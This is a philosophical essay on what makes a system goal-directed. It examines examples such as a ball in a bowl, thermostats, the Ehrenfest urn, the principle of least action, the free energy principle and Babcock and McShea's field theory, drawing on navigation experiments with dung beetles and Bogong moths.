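The energy calculation establishes the second premise, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the first and explain what else a goal requires.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, accept the conclusion and count the ball as minimally goal-directed. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have moved towards this view. Their original definition excluded the ball, since its energy comes from gravity and from whoever knocks it, but Nahas notes that in 1950 they allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. Tugby sees no obvious reason to reject the conclusion, because anyone who allows degrees of goal-directedness can put the ball near the bottom of the scale and a homing missile much higher.

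This position is consistent, but it makes goal-directedness extremely common. A cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it starts, and cools again after someone adds hot water. If the tea has a goal, we learn very little about a bacterium by showing that it has one too.

### Three proposed repairs

To exclude the ball, Nagel required that the variables controlling a system be independent of one another. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When it runs too fast, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and let in more steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. Nagel took this to show that the two variables are independent, and that the system regulates itself because someone has linked them. In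 the bowl, by contrast, the ball's displacement fixes the force that pushes it back, so the two cannot vary independently.

However, the result depends on which variables we choose. The ball's position and speed are independent, because a ball can pass the same point at any speed. We can also separate the ball from the bowl, just as Nagel separated the governor from the engine. On a flat table, no force brings a displaced ball back. To exclude the ball, Nagel would need a reason to prefer his description of it to these.

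A more direct repair is to require negative feedback. Tugby thinks this clearly rules out the ball, and it probably does if feedback requires a part that acts as a sensor. But behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system has such a part. Consider a heater that supplies heat in proportion to the error, on a day when the temperature outside is constant, and a ball sinking through thick syrup near the bottom of its bowl. If x is the distance from the end state, measured in degrees for the room and in centimetres for the ball, both obey the equation

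dx/dt = −rx

where r is a positive constant. In words, each system returns at a rate proportional to how far it has to go. An observer who saw only a graph of x could not tell which system had produced it. To find the difference we have to look inside. The heater contains a part that registers the temperature, and a weak signal from this part releases a much larger supply of energy. In the bowl, the slope pushes the ball directly. The requirement of feedback can therefore exclude the ball, but only if we stop defining goal-directedness purely by behaviour.

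It is also hard to say what counts as a sensor. In a star like the Sun, if nuclear fusion speeds up, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. The star supplies its own energy and corrects its own deviations, yet few people would say it has the goal of burning steadily. Nagel could not exclude the star on the grounds that nothing in it has the function of detecting temperature, because he explained functions as contributions to a system's goals and so could not use them to explain what a goal is.

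The philosopher Mark Bedau argued in 1992 that systems which merely return to equilibrium are not goal-directed, because reaching equilibrium has no value for them. On his account, an end is a goal only if reaching it is good for the system. The ball is no better off at the bottom of the bowl than at the rim, whereas a bacterium that reaches food is more likely to survive. Bedau's requirement also excludes the thermostat, because a temperature of 20 °C benefits the people in the room and not the thermostat, and the homing missile, because it destroys itself when it hits its target. This fits Nahas's argument that the early cyberneticians left out the individual whose goals they were supposed to be explaining, and that a machine's purpose always depends on the people who make or use it.

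Bedau's requirement separates the ball from the bacterium better than the others, but it needs an account of what is good for a system. If the good is whatever fulfils a thing's natural end, as some followers of Aristotle hold, the definition is circular. If the good is survival, the requirement wrongly excludes goals that an animal dies pursuing. Pacific salmon, for example, struggle upstream to spawn and die soon afterward. Counting reproduction as a good too would include the salmon, but we would then need to explain why leaving offspring is good for a fish that dies doing so.

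### Searching for something that is not there

A woman who looks in the refrigerator for milk, not knowing that someone else finished it, is clearly looking for milk. But there is no milk to send her signals, so negative feedback from the goal cannot be guiding her. Nor is her behaviour plastic with respect to the milk, because she cannot reach it by any route. The same difficulty arises when the goal exists but the system fails to reach it. For example, a missile that chases a decoy was still aiming at the aircraft. Tugby traces objections of this kind back to Taylor in 1950.

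If success does not identify the goal, behaviour may fit several goals equally well. Tugby supposes that on some nights his baby son has cried while his parents slept through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Since he got none of these, the crying by itself does not show which he wanted. If a goal is just a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits all three goals, then no further fact, known or unknown to the parents, could make one of them the right answer.

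One reply appeals to what would have happened in other circumstances. The criterion already does this, because S and D include states and disturbances that the system may never meet. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The door never opens, but if it had, the dog would have gone out, so getting out is its goal. Tugby points out that the dog might have felt freezing air on its nose and decided to stay inside. We could add "provided its goal did not change", but that uses the idea we are defining. Adding "in ideal conditions" is little better, since we need to know the dog's goal to know which conditions are ideal for it.

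Tugby also asks what makes statements about hypothetical behaviour true. If the dog would leave because it wants to get out, the goal explains the hypothetical behaviour and cannot also be defined by it. This objection is weaker for simple machines, because an engineer can explain from the wiring alone why a thermostat would have switched on the heating in a colder room. But the shape of the bowl explains in the same way what the ball would have done. Hypothetical behaviour therefore helps the definition cover failed goals, but it doesn't help exclude the ball.

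Another reply locates the goal in an inner representation. The philosopher Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that feedback comes from a representation of the target, not from the target itself, and that a thermostat's dial position is such a representation. On this view, a system can keep a goal it fails to reach. If the boiler breaks down in January, the dial still points to 20 °C, so the goal remains the same. The view also covers the missing milk, because the woman can represent milk that does not exist. Perry had proposed something similar in 1917 in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, where he defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects.

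It is less clear whether the dial represents anything. Suppose a factory fits the dial crooked, so that when it points to 20 the heating holds the room at 17 °C. If the printed number sets the goal, the goal is 20 °C, but only because of how people read the dial. If the position of the contact sets it, the goal is 17 °C, but then "representation" just means the part of the mechanism that determines where the temperature settles. The shape of the bowl determines where the ball settles in much the same way. A stricter notion of representation would exclude the bowl, but it might exclude the thermostat too.

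Tugby concludes that patterns of behaviour are evidence of goal-directedness but do not constitute it. He suggests that goal-directedness often rests on powers, which are properties directed toward an outcome whether or not it ever happens. Sugar, for example, is soluble even if it never gets wet. This account allows for goals that are never reached, but it gives up the original aim of explaining goals without presupposing direction toward an end.

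### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player can anticipate a computer's next move this way without knowing anything about its circuits. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the full sense, and there is no deeper fact to discover. Some researchers have since based formal measures of goal-directedness in artificial systems on this idea. The stance is also useful for studying animals. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, agreed with Dennett that it was too early to give up explaining animal behaviour by beliefs and desires.

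Dennett knew that the stance can work trivially. We can predict what a lectern will do by supposing that it wants to stay where it is, but we learn nothing new. Similarly, we can predict where the ball will end up by supposing that it wants to reach the bottom. But we can predict this just as easily from the fact that its energy always falls, so on this test the ball has no goal worth mentioning.

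The test seems to make goals depend on what the observer knows. Before Newton, assuming that a stone seeks its natural place may have been the best available way to predict that it would fall, but stones did not lose a goal when Newton published a better theory. Dennett's answer was that the patterns we find from the intentional stance are real, and not just a convenient way of talking. He imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body as she orders shares. They would predict every sound she made, but they might not notice that she could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with different movements, and they would then be missing a fact about her.

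A description in terms of goals is useful partly because the system it describes is plastic, meaning that many different routes lead to the same result. The description's usefulness is therefore evidence of how the system behaves, but not of whose end the behaviour serves. Someone who had never heard of liver flukes could suppose that an infected ant wanted to reach the top of a blade of grass, and so correctly predict each evening that it would climb one, even though the climb benefits the fluke and not the ant.

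## Tendencies toward equilibrium and least action

A ball settles at the bottom of a bowl only because the bowl has the right shape. Sugar spreads through water without any such arrangement, since every isolated system moves toward equilibrium whatever it is made of. If that movement counts as pursuing an end, purpose belongs to physical law itself and not only to certain objects. The principle of least action seems to support the same conclusion, because it defines a moving body's path by reference to where it ends.

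### The sugar's "aim"

Schrödinger wrote that the sugar in his sealed case had "reached its aim" once all the pure water had moved into the glass of sugared water. The sugar does little to bring this about. Water evaporates from both glasses and condenses in both, but the sugar dilutes the water in its own glass, so slightly fewer water molecules escape from there each second. If sugar makes up a tenth of the solution's weight, the difference is about 0.6 per cent, which is enough to move water across until the other glass is empty. The sugar stays in its glass, apart from what overflows.

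"Aim" could mean merely the state in which the process stops. It could also mean a state that the system reaches from many starting points and regains after a disturbance. The sugar has an aim in this second sense, because if someone refills the empty glass with pure water, that water will move across too. Mayr called such processes teleomatic, meaning that they reach an end state through physical law alone.

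Just before the example of the sealed case, Schrödinger wrote that lifeless systems usually reach equilibrium very quickly. He included the example only to avoid being accused of overlooking the slow exceptions, which he said "could never be mistaken for life". If equilibrium is the aim of all matter, an organism spends its life delaying it, so it is hard to see the organism's purposes as a more developed form of that aim.

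### The Ehrenfest urn

In 1907 the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a simple model that shows where the tendency toward equilibrium comes from. It starts with 100 numbered balls in one urn and none in a second. At each step, a number from 1 to 100 is drawn at random, and the ball with that number moves to the other urn.

Suppose the first urn holds n balls. The chance that the next move takes a ball out of it is n/100, and the chance that the move puts one in is (100 − n)/100. The expected change in n is therefore

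(100 − n)/100 − n/100 = −(n − 50)/50

The excess over 50 shrinks by an average of 2 per cent at each step. It starts at 50, so after t steps the expected excess is 50 × 0.98^t.

| Steps | Expected number in the first urn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 68 |
| 100 | 57 |
| 200 | 51 |

As in diffusion, nothing pulls the balls toward an even split. When the first urn holds 80 balls, a move out is four times as likely as a move in, but only because it holds four times as many balls as the second. The system also recovers from disturbance. If someone moves 20 balls from the second urn to the first after an even split, the first urn's expected count falls from 70 to about 53 over the next 100 steps. The count keeps fluctuating afterwards, but it stays between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. If we take that range as the end state, the urn passes the tests of plasticity and persistence almost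 as well as the ball in the bowl.

However, the tendency depends on the number of balls, even when the rule for moving them stays the same. With only four balls, all of them return to the first urn once every 16 steps on average, and an observer would see no goal. With 100 balls, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 4 × 10²² years at one step a second.

The rule also doesn't favour approaching the even split over leaving it. Once the urns have settled, a film of them would look the same played backward. Whenever the count reaches 70, it has usually climbed there from near 50 and will usually fall back, so departures are as common as returns. The count moves in one direction at the beginning because we chose to start with every ball in one urn.

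The even split is also an end state only if we group the arrangements by how many balls each urn holds. If we keep track of the numbers on the balls, every arrangement is equally likely in the long run, including the one with all the balls in the first urn. We nearly always find the urns close to an even split because, as with the sugar, far more arrangements look even than lopsided. The tendency is real and we can use it to make predictions, but we can explain it by counting arrangements, without supposing that the system favours any of them.

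### Paths that seem to depend on their ends

A different argument for purpose comes from the laws of motion. In 1662 the mathematician Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels between two points by the route that takes the least time. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, illustrates this with an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. A lifeguard who wants to reach a swimmer quickly runs along the beach before entering the water, because running is faster than swimming. Light likewise bends at the surface of a pond, so more of its route lies in the air, where it travels faster.

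The principle of least action covers moving bodies as well. In its modern form, the action of a path is

S = ∫ (T − V) dt

where T is the energy of motion, V is the potential energy (for a thrown ball, its energy of height) and the integral runs from the start of the path to its end. In words, we take the difference between the two energies at each moment and add it up over the whole journey.

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. We can imagine many paths it might take between the throw and the catch. The table compares paths of the form y = at(2 − t), where y is the height in metres, t is the time in seconds and a is the greatest height in metres.

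| Greatest height (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −27.2 |
| 4.9 | −32.0 |
| 7 | −26.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |

A real ball rises 4.9 metres, the height that gives the lowest action. To find this path, we had to know when and where the ball would be caught, and we compared it with paths the ball never took. Feynman asked how light could find out which route was quickest, and whether it could "smell the nearby paths".

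The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz saw no conflict between causes and purposes. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) recounts his view that we can explain every fact in two ways, by the causes that produce it or by the purpose it serves. Pierre Maupertuis, who announced the principle of least action in 1744, went further and held that the Creator had given nature the purpose of working as economically as possible. He called the action "the true expense of Nature". His version of it was a body's mass times its speed times the distance it travelled, added up along the path.

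Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that this idea failed because nobody could give it a consistent mathematical form. A resource that nature uses sparingly needs a zero point and a difference between using it and gaining it. But Maupertuis's ally Leonhard Euler found that the sign of the action made no difference and that its total included an arbitrary constant. The same formula could also be rewritten in terms of a quantity that Leibniz believed nature conserves, which raised the question of whether nature saves action or merely keeps it constant. Finally, a body at rest follows no path and has no action to minimise, so Maupertuis needed separate versions of his principle for motion, collisions and equilibrium. Veldman thinks no single difficulty was fatal, but together they left no universal resource for nature to economise.

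### Replies to the purposive reading

Physicists can derive ordinary step-by-step equations from the principle. If the action of a whole path is as low as possible, the action of each short stretch must be too, or we could improve the whole by changing that stretch. So take three moments separated by a very short interval ε, with the ball at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃. Hold y₁ and y₃ fixed and vary y₂. The action of this stretch is approximately

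(m/2ε)[(y₂ − y₁)² + (y₃ − y₂)²] − εV(y₂)

where m is the ball's mass. At the lowest value a tiny change in y₂ makes no difference, which requires

m(y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/ε² = −V′(y₂)

The left side is mass times acceleration and the right side is the force, so this is Newton's second law. It gives the ball's next position from the previous two, with no reference to the catch.

*Between Laws and Models* concludes from this equivalence that an explanation by ordinary causes is at least as good as one by ends. This conclusion is rightly modest because, as Glick points out, equivalence holds in both directions and so cannot show which law explains the other.

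The word "least" is a further problem for the purposive reading. The modern principle requires only that the action be stationary, meaning that small changes to the path don't change the action to first order, and this is true at a maximum as well as a minimum. Veldman describes an eighteenth-century example in which light travels from a lamp to an eye by way of a concave mirror. If the mirror curves sharply enough, every nearby route is shorter than the one the light takes. Nature cannot be economising in that case, although a determined defender might say that it prefers a minimum wherever the geometry allows one.

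Glick also observes that the calculation assumes both ends of the path. We specified the catch, and the ball has no tendency to bring it about. Like the stray firework, the ball does not correct its course if a gust blows it sideways, so it fails the test of persistence. We can still apply the principle to the rest of its flight by putting in the new landing place. The urn passes the test, but its rule does not refer to an end. Treating least action and equilibrium as two signs of the same purpose combines features that need not occur together, since a ball moving in a frictionless bowl obeys least action but never settles.

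The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem thinks quantum theory has completely removed the purposive reading. Feynman showed how to calculate a particle's behaviour by adding up contributions from every possible path. Each contribution has a phase, an angle equal to the path's action S divided by ħ, which is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For our ball the phase is about 3 × 10³⁵ radians, so even tiny changes of path shift it by many full turns, and the contributions cancel. They reinforce one another only near the path where the action is stationary, so nothing has to select that path in advance.

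Glick doubts that Feynman's paths supply a physical process to replace the purpose, because they lie in an abstract space of possible configurations and Feynman seems to have regarded them as a tool for calculation. Glick prefers to treat least action as a constraint on which motions are possible, comparable to the conservation of energy. Like energy conservation, it survived the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity, which led the physicist Max Planck to rank it highest among physical laws. Such a constraint may explain why a body moves as it does, but it describes the whole course of the motion, not a later state that the body pursues.

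### Who still defends purpose in physics

Brock and Kampourakis (2022), in *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education*, also appeal to constraints. They accept some explanations that cite end states, but not those that imply inanimate objects act intentionally. More boldly, Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, draws on Leibniz's idea that possible things strive for existence and asks in what sense a body's possible paths are real, including those it does not take.

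Tugby explains nature in terms of powers, or dispositions, and some philosophers extend this reading to basic physics by defining mass through its powers to attract other bodies and to resist acceleration. The reading fits the step-by-step equations better than least action, because a power belongs to one object at the present moment, while the action belongs to a whole path. If anything with mass has directed powers, direction is also too common to tell us much about a bacterium, as with the cooling cup of tea.

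A recent attempt to measure purpose has a similar problem. In *A Metric for the Entropic Purpose of a System*, a preprint that has not passed peer review, Parker, Jeynes and Walker (2025) define a quantity called "entropic purpose" and propose that systems follow the path that minimizes it. They show that it approximately equals the new information a system creates, and they stress that it is impersonal and has none of the philosophical properties of human purposes. But they also say that information and random noise have the same physical properties, and differ in whether there is a method for decoding the signal. Anyone using the measure must therefore decide what counts as information before measuring purpose.

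### The free energy principle

The most ambitious modern theory of this kind is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed in 2005 to explain how the brain's cortex responds to stimuli. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), the basic fact it tries to explain is homeostasis, the ability of organisms to keep quantities such as blood sugar within a suitable range. Its scope has since grown greatly, and its central claim, according to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), is that we can interpret any self-organising system, of any type or scale, as making inferences about its surroundings.

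Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, set out the steps. The theory divides the world into external states, internal states and a boundary between them. The boundary consists of sensory states, which the outside affects, and active states, through which the system affects the outside. In a cell these might be its receptors and the parts that move it. The boundary must form a "Markov blanket", which means that once we know its state, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones. The system must also have settled into a steady state, so that each state b of the boundary has a definite long-run probability p(b). The free energy is then

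F = −log p(b) + D

The first term is the "surprise", which is large when the boundary is in a rare state. D, which is never negative, measures the gap between the probabilities that the internal states encode for the outside world and the correct ones.

Suppose sugar occupies a cell's single receptor 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.22 when the receptor is occupied and 1.61 when it is empty. Suppose also that when the receptor is occupied, there is more sugar nearby nine times out of ten. If the cell's internal state encodes that probability, D is zero and F is 0.22. If it encodes an even chance instead, D is 0.51 and F rises to 0.73. The cell can lower its free energy by adjusting its internal state, which is called perception in the theory, or by moving to where its receptor is more likely to be occupied, which is called action.

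The apparent goal is just whatever state the system is usually in, and a system that lasts will spend most of its time in its common states. The urns behave the same way. The surprise of finding all 100 balls in the first urn is about 69, compared with about 2.5 for an exactly even split, so on average the system moves from high surprise to low. The urns have no Markov blanket and fall outside Friston's theory, but they show that falling surprise alone is not evidence of purpose.

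Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, tested the theory's language on Watt's governor, whose swinging arms control a steam engine's valve. Near its normal speed, the engine obeys the equation

dΔω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ Δψ

where Δω is the error in the engine's speed, Δψ is the error in the angle of the arms, ψ₀ is their normal angle, I measures how hard the flywheel is to speed up or slow down, and k is a constant. In words, the engine slows down when the arms are too high and speeds up when they are too low.

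Baltieri and colleagues then described the governor as an agent that senses the angle of its arms and expects this angle to be ψ₀. They made the expectation too strong for any measurement to change, so the agent could reduce the error only by acting. With suitable constants, minimising free energy gave exactly the same equation. For this, they had to set the agent's confidence in its measurements equal to k/I, which makes it lower for a governor on a heavier flywheel. Nobody could find this confidence by taking the governor apart. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the model belongs to the observer. Looking for it inside the machine, they argue, is a mistake like saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. They add that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

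Their main worry is that almost any system fits such a description, so it would explain little about the systems that really think or act for ends. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) tries to restore a distinction. The governor can *be* a model of its environment for an observer, whereas a brain may *have* a model that it uses. We are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads to new testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made. The test is useful, but the evidence that a system passes it has to come from studying that system, because the free energy principle applies to both kinds.

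Aguilera and colleagues raise almost the opposite objection, that the strict derivation applies to very few systems. They worked through it for some of the simplest systems that affect their environment and are affected by it, with linear equations and weak connections. Even there, the required Markov blanket and the other conditions on how the parts interact held only within a very narrow range. These conditions required a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. The derivation also seemed to rest on a confusion between the average rate of change and the rate of change of the average. They compare this to evolution, where even if a population's actions maximise fitness on average, this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, which depends on its own history. The two objections are compatible, because Baltieri and colleagues chose a model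 to fit their machine, while Aguilera and colleagues asked when the model follows from the physics.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted these results but denied that they undermine the principle. They blamed the confusion over averages on misleading notation in earlier papers, and said that the principle never required the two quantities to be equal. They discussed only part of the critique, and did not answer the finding that the conditions rarely hold. They also conceded that the principle does not establish whether systems really minimise free energy or whether we can merely describe them as if they did. If they are right, the principle cannot show that a system has a purpose of its own.

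Later work has kept the language of control and goals. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) shows that, given the sensory states, the expected internal and active states minimise free energy, and that we can read them as a controller at work. The result concerns averages, and in one of the paper's examples the average free energy does not fall steadily. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) describes the behaviour as a path of least action and calls the theory normative because it concerns the form adaptive behaviour must take in any material. But the long-run probabilities measure only how common a state is, not whether it is good. A shallow lake can remain choked with algae for decades, and the mathematics would assign that state as little surprise as clear water in a healthy lake.

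## Fields as the source of direction

The ball in the bowl moves inside something larger than itself, and so does a bacterium swimming toward sugar through water that has more sugar on one side. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock think that goal-directed things in general move inside a larger physical structure that directs them. They call this structure a field and their account field theory. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) treat persistence and plasticity as typical signs of goal-directedness rather than its definition, and ask what makes them possible.

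### Mechanism, entity and field

The account has three levels. When a torpedo homes in on a ship by sound, the torpedo is the entity with the goal. Its motor, rudder and electronics are the mechanism, one level down. The sound spreading from the ship is the field, one level up. If a current drags the torpedo off course, the sound still surrounds it, so it can turn back toward the ship. It can also start from anywhere within range of the sound. Babcock and McShea contrast this "upper direction" with the sideways push that one billiard ball gives another. The push moves the second ball but does not bring it back to its path after a further knock.

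Whether something counts as an entity or a field depends on the level considered. A cell in an embryo is an entity inside the chemical gradient around it, but it acts as a field for its own parts. "External" is relative too, since the gradient is outside the cell but inside the embryo. When Babcock and McShea write that "it is always and only the field that directs", they mean that direction comes from outside the entity, which may itself be a small part of an organism.

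McShea and Babcock consider the mechanism essential but deny that it gives any guidance. A young sunflower follows the sun because one side of it grows faster than the other, and it also has an internal daily rhythm. Yet in a greenhouse with a fixed light, sunflowers stop swinging from east to west. The growth mechanism still works, but nothing in it indicates where the sun is. Similarly, McShea and Babcock note that a mechanical watch that runs slow stays wrong until someone resets it, whereas a watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself. Schrödinger's clock is therefore orderly but not goal-directed in their sense.

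They also reject Schrödinger's idea that the chromosomes both contain the plan of the body and carry it out. Genes lie inside single cells, and a cell's DNA has no map of the embryo. A programme that fixed in advance when each cell moves, where it goes and what it becomes would be fragile, because one early mistake would throw off everything after it. In their view, genes make the substances that form large gradients, and these gradients direct the cells, as the Bicoid gradient does in the fruit-fly embryo.

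### Beetles, turtles and flatworms

Some dung beetles roll a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, which makes other beetles less likely to steal it. The biologist Marie Dacke and her colleagues studied a nocturnal species in *Dung Beetles Use the Milky Way for Orientation* (2013). On moonless nights they filmed beetles from above and measured how far each one rolled its ball to get 120 centimetres from its starting point. Some beetles wore cardboard caps that hid the sky. Others wore transparent caps of the same shape, to check whether the cap itself hindered them.

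| Condition | Average path length (cm) |
|---|---|
| Perfectly straight path | 120 |
| Transparent cap | 143 |
| No cap | 208 |
| Cardboard cap | 477 |

The beetles that could not see the sky rolled about four times as far as they needed to. The difference between beetles with a transparent cap and those with no cap was small enough to be due to chance.

A cardboard cap hides everything overhead, so this experiment could not show which part of the sky mattered. The researchers took the beetles to a planetarium, where the beetles kept their course as well with only the Milky Way as with a full starry sky. Scientific American reports that they got lost when the planetarium showed only 18 bright stars. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea mistakenly describe the cap experiment as a test of polarised light, but the result supports their argument either way. *The Dung Beetle Dance*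 explains that a beetle needs an external reference to steer by because senses and muscles are never perfectly precise. Without one, small errors will bend the path of any animal or machine.

Babcock and McShea's other example of a navigator is the sea turtle, which uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. They offer it as an illustration and describe no experiment. The example makes their idea easy to picture because the field surrounds the turtle wherever it goes.

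Their best evidence comes from the biologist Michael Levin's work on flatworms. Researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of the remaining piece, which can then grow a head at each end. If they cut off the ends again, the worm regrows two heads every time, although nobody has changed its genes. Genes alone therefore do not determine which body plan a worm regrows, and the electrical field itself seems to hold the target. However, the worm's own cells produce that field, so the experiment does not show that it can direct the cells independently of their own activity.

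### What the animal contributes

The claim that an animal's internal mechanisms supply no direction at all is harder to defend. *Varieties of visual navigation in insects* classes the beetles' behaviour as "goalless orientation", because each beetle holds a constant course in a random direction. Two beetles that leave the same pile under the same sky may go opposite ways, so the sky does not determine a beetle's course, but it does help the beetle keep to it. The sky also looks the same from either side of the pile, although Babcock and McShea write that only the light overhead carries information about where the pile is.

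The biologist Lars Chittka, in National Geographic's *Dung beetles watch the galaxy, that's how they roll*, wondered whether the Milky Way is special to the beetles or whether they would use anything fixed, such as a tree or a mountain. Khaldy, Tocco and colleagues (2021) report in *Compass Cue Integration and Its Relation to the Visual Ecology* that most day-active beetles in open country steer mainly by the sun, while those that live among trees and tall grass steer mainly by polarised light. Both fields are present in daylight, so which one directs a beetle depends partly on its species.

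For an animal that steers by a compass, we can separate the two contributions:

heading = orientation of the sky + a

where a is the angle that the animal keeps to the sky. The field supplies the orientation and the animal supplies the angle. A torpedo is different because the sound comes from its target, so the field itself shows which way the ship lies. The earth's magnetic field does not single out one beach in this way. Turtles from different beaches swim in the same field, and each returns to its own.

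An experiment on Bogong moths shows the two contributions. In spring these Australian moths fly up to 1,000 kilometres to cool mountain caves they have never visited, and in autumn they fly back. Dreyer, Adden and colleagues (2025), in *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, tethered migrating moths in a flight simulator, cancelled the earth's magnetic field and projected a night sky above them. The moths flew on average toward 168° (roughly south) in spring and 341° (roughly north) in autumn. The researchers then rotated the sky by 180°. Moths that kept the same angle to the stars would now fly toward 348° in spring and 161° in autumn, and the measured averages were 355° and 167°. When the researchers scattered the stars at random, the moths lost their direction.

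The stars therefore guide the moths, as field theory predicts, but the angle the moths keep to the stars changes with the season. The researchers projected each season's own sky, so a defender of field theory could say that the two fields were different. But neither sky shows where the caves are, so the moth must inherit some link between the pattern of the stars and the direction it should take. Recordings from the moths' brains also suggest that the change happens inside the animal. On average, the 18 nerve cells with a single preferred direction fired most when the moth faced south, in both seasons. If the rest of the compass works the same way, the moth reads the sky the same way all year but uses the reading differently in each season.

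Babcock and McShea anticipated this kind of objection. They imagine an organism that swims toward light in one phase of its life and away from it in another, because a gene has switched. They see two goal-directed systems here. The light directs the organism's movement in both phases, while a larger chemical field inside the organism probably directs the gene. They trace such chemical fields to natural selection, which acts through the surroundings of the whole species.

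This may explain how the organism came to have its setting. But the organism moves in opposite directions in the two phases under the same light, so the light alone cannot determine its goal. Similarly, a person sets a thermostat's dial, but after that the dial holds the target and the room's air supplies only the current temperature. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that an entity can correct its course only if something outside it reveals the error. The field may also determine the goal, as it seems to in the flatworm, but in the moth the animal's own state helps determine it.

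### How much counts as a field

Any physical structure can be a field if it is larger than the things inside it and acts on them consistently. Babcock and McShea's examples include gravity, the skin of a balloon, the bank of a lake, an advertising campaign, and the laws and customs that govern paying for a pack of gum. They chose as a difficult case caribou, which often migrate to escape mosquitoes, though a mosquito is much smaller than a caribou. But at their summer peak the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh about 44,000 tonnes, and they can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. The herd moves toward places with fewer mosquitoes, much as a cell follows a chemical gradient, so Babcock and McShea count the whole mosquito population as a field.

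One objection is that a concept this broad can be made to fit anything. They reply that "mechanism" is just as broad, yet useful to scientists. This is true, but a mechanism explains something only when researchers identify its parts and show what happens without them. Fields can meet the same standard, as the Milky Way did in the planetarium. Calling an advertising campaign a field tells us little unless researchers have done similar work on it.

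Persistence and plasticity may also occur without a directing field. In the Ehrenfest model, the urns surround their balls as a balloon's skin surrounds its gas, but they do not push the balls toward an even split. Random draws keep restoring that split.

Babcock and McShea could accept this as an exception, because they claim only to have found a regularity among goal-directed things and do not offer a strict definition. They also concede that their theory does not predict whether a given thing will be goal-directed when it enters a field. The theory is therefore most useful as advice to researchers. When an animal keeps correcting its course, they should look for something outside it that makes the correction possible.

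### Why the ball has so little

McShea and Babcock's count of nested levels and parallel systems ranks the ball far below the beetle. They compare the ball to a tent, which shelters with a single barrier, and the beetle to a house, where rooms contain dressers and dressers contain drawers. Their count measures complexity, not success in reaching an end. Nagel's measure is the range of changes a system can compensate for, and it could rank the ball higher, because a heavy ball in a deep bowl can return to the bottom after a knock that would kill a beetle.

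In their account, counting levels inside the beetle is consistent with direction always coming from outside, because each inner level can act as a field for the parts within it. A beetle therefore contains many small cases of outside direction. The ball has no such levels, and its only field is the gravity around it.

### Wants and intentions

Babcock and McShea place a person's intention to buy bread inside the person but outside conscious thought. They follow the philosopher David Hume, who held that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act and that a desire is also needed. Like the intention to clear the pine cones, the desire for bread outlasts distractions and keeps bringing the person's thoughts back to buying it. Babcock and McShea conclude that the desire is a field and the thoughts move within it.

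They mean this literally. If they are right, a desire is a large physical pattern, probably of nerve activity, that contains the parts of the brain responsible for thought and movement. They add that desires themselves have outside causes, such as the smell of bread or a newspaper advertisement. They trace even an infant's apparently innate fear of spiders to the gradients that shaped its brain and to natural selection.

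McShea and Babcock call the proposal speculative and admit that neurobiology has so far given it no positive support. A desire could have a lasting influence on thought without physically surrounding it. A thermostat's dial, for example, can stay in one position and regulate a room's temperature all winter without enclosing the room. One common model of voluntary action, a chain of signals from the front of the brain to the areas that control movement, would not require enclosure. Because the proposal concerns the brain's physical structure, research could eventually show whether it is right.

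### Freedom and control

Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that an organism can have freedom even if fields outside it direct it. In their view, freedom is always freedom from some particular field, and it can exist even if physical laws determine every event. The helium atoms in a drifting balloon, for example, have to go where the balloon goes, but they are free to move about inside it.

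They describe three ways a thing can be free from a field. Something can knock it off its path, as when one bus passenger bumps into another. Another field can overlap the first, as when wind blows a beach ball against a river's current. Or the freedom can come from what happens inside the thing, as when an employee ignores a demand to work harder. They call this last kind autonomous freedom, and they accept that the other two are far from the ordinary meaning of "freedom".

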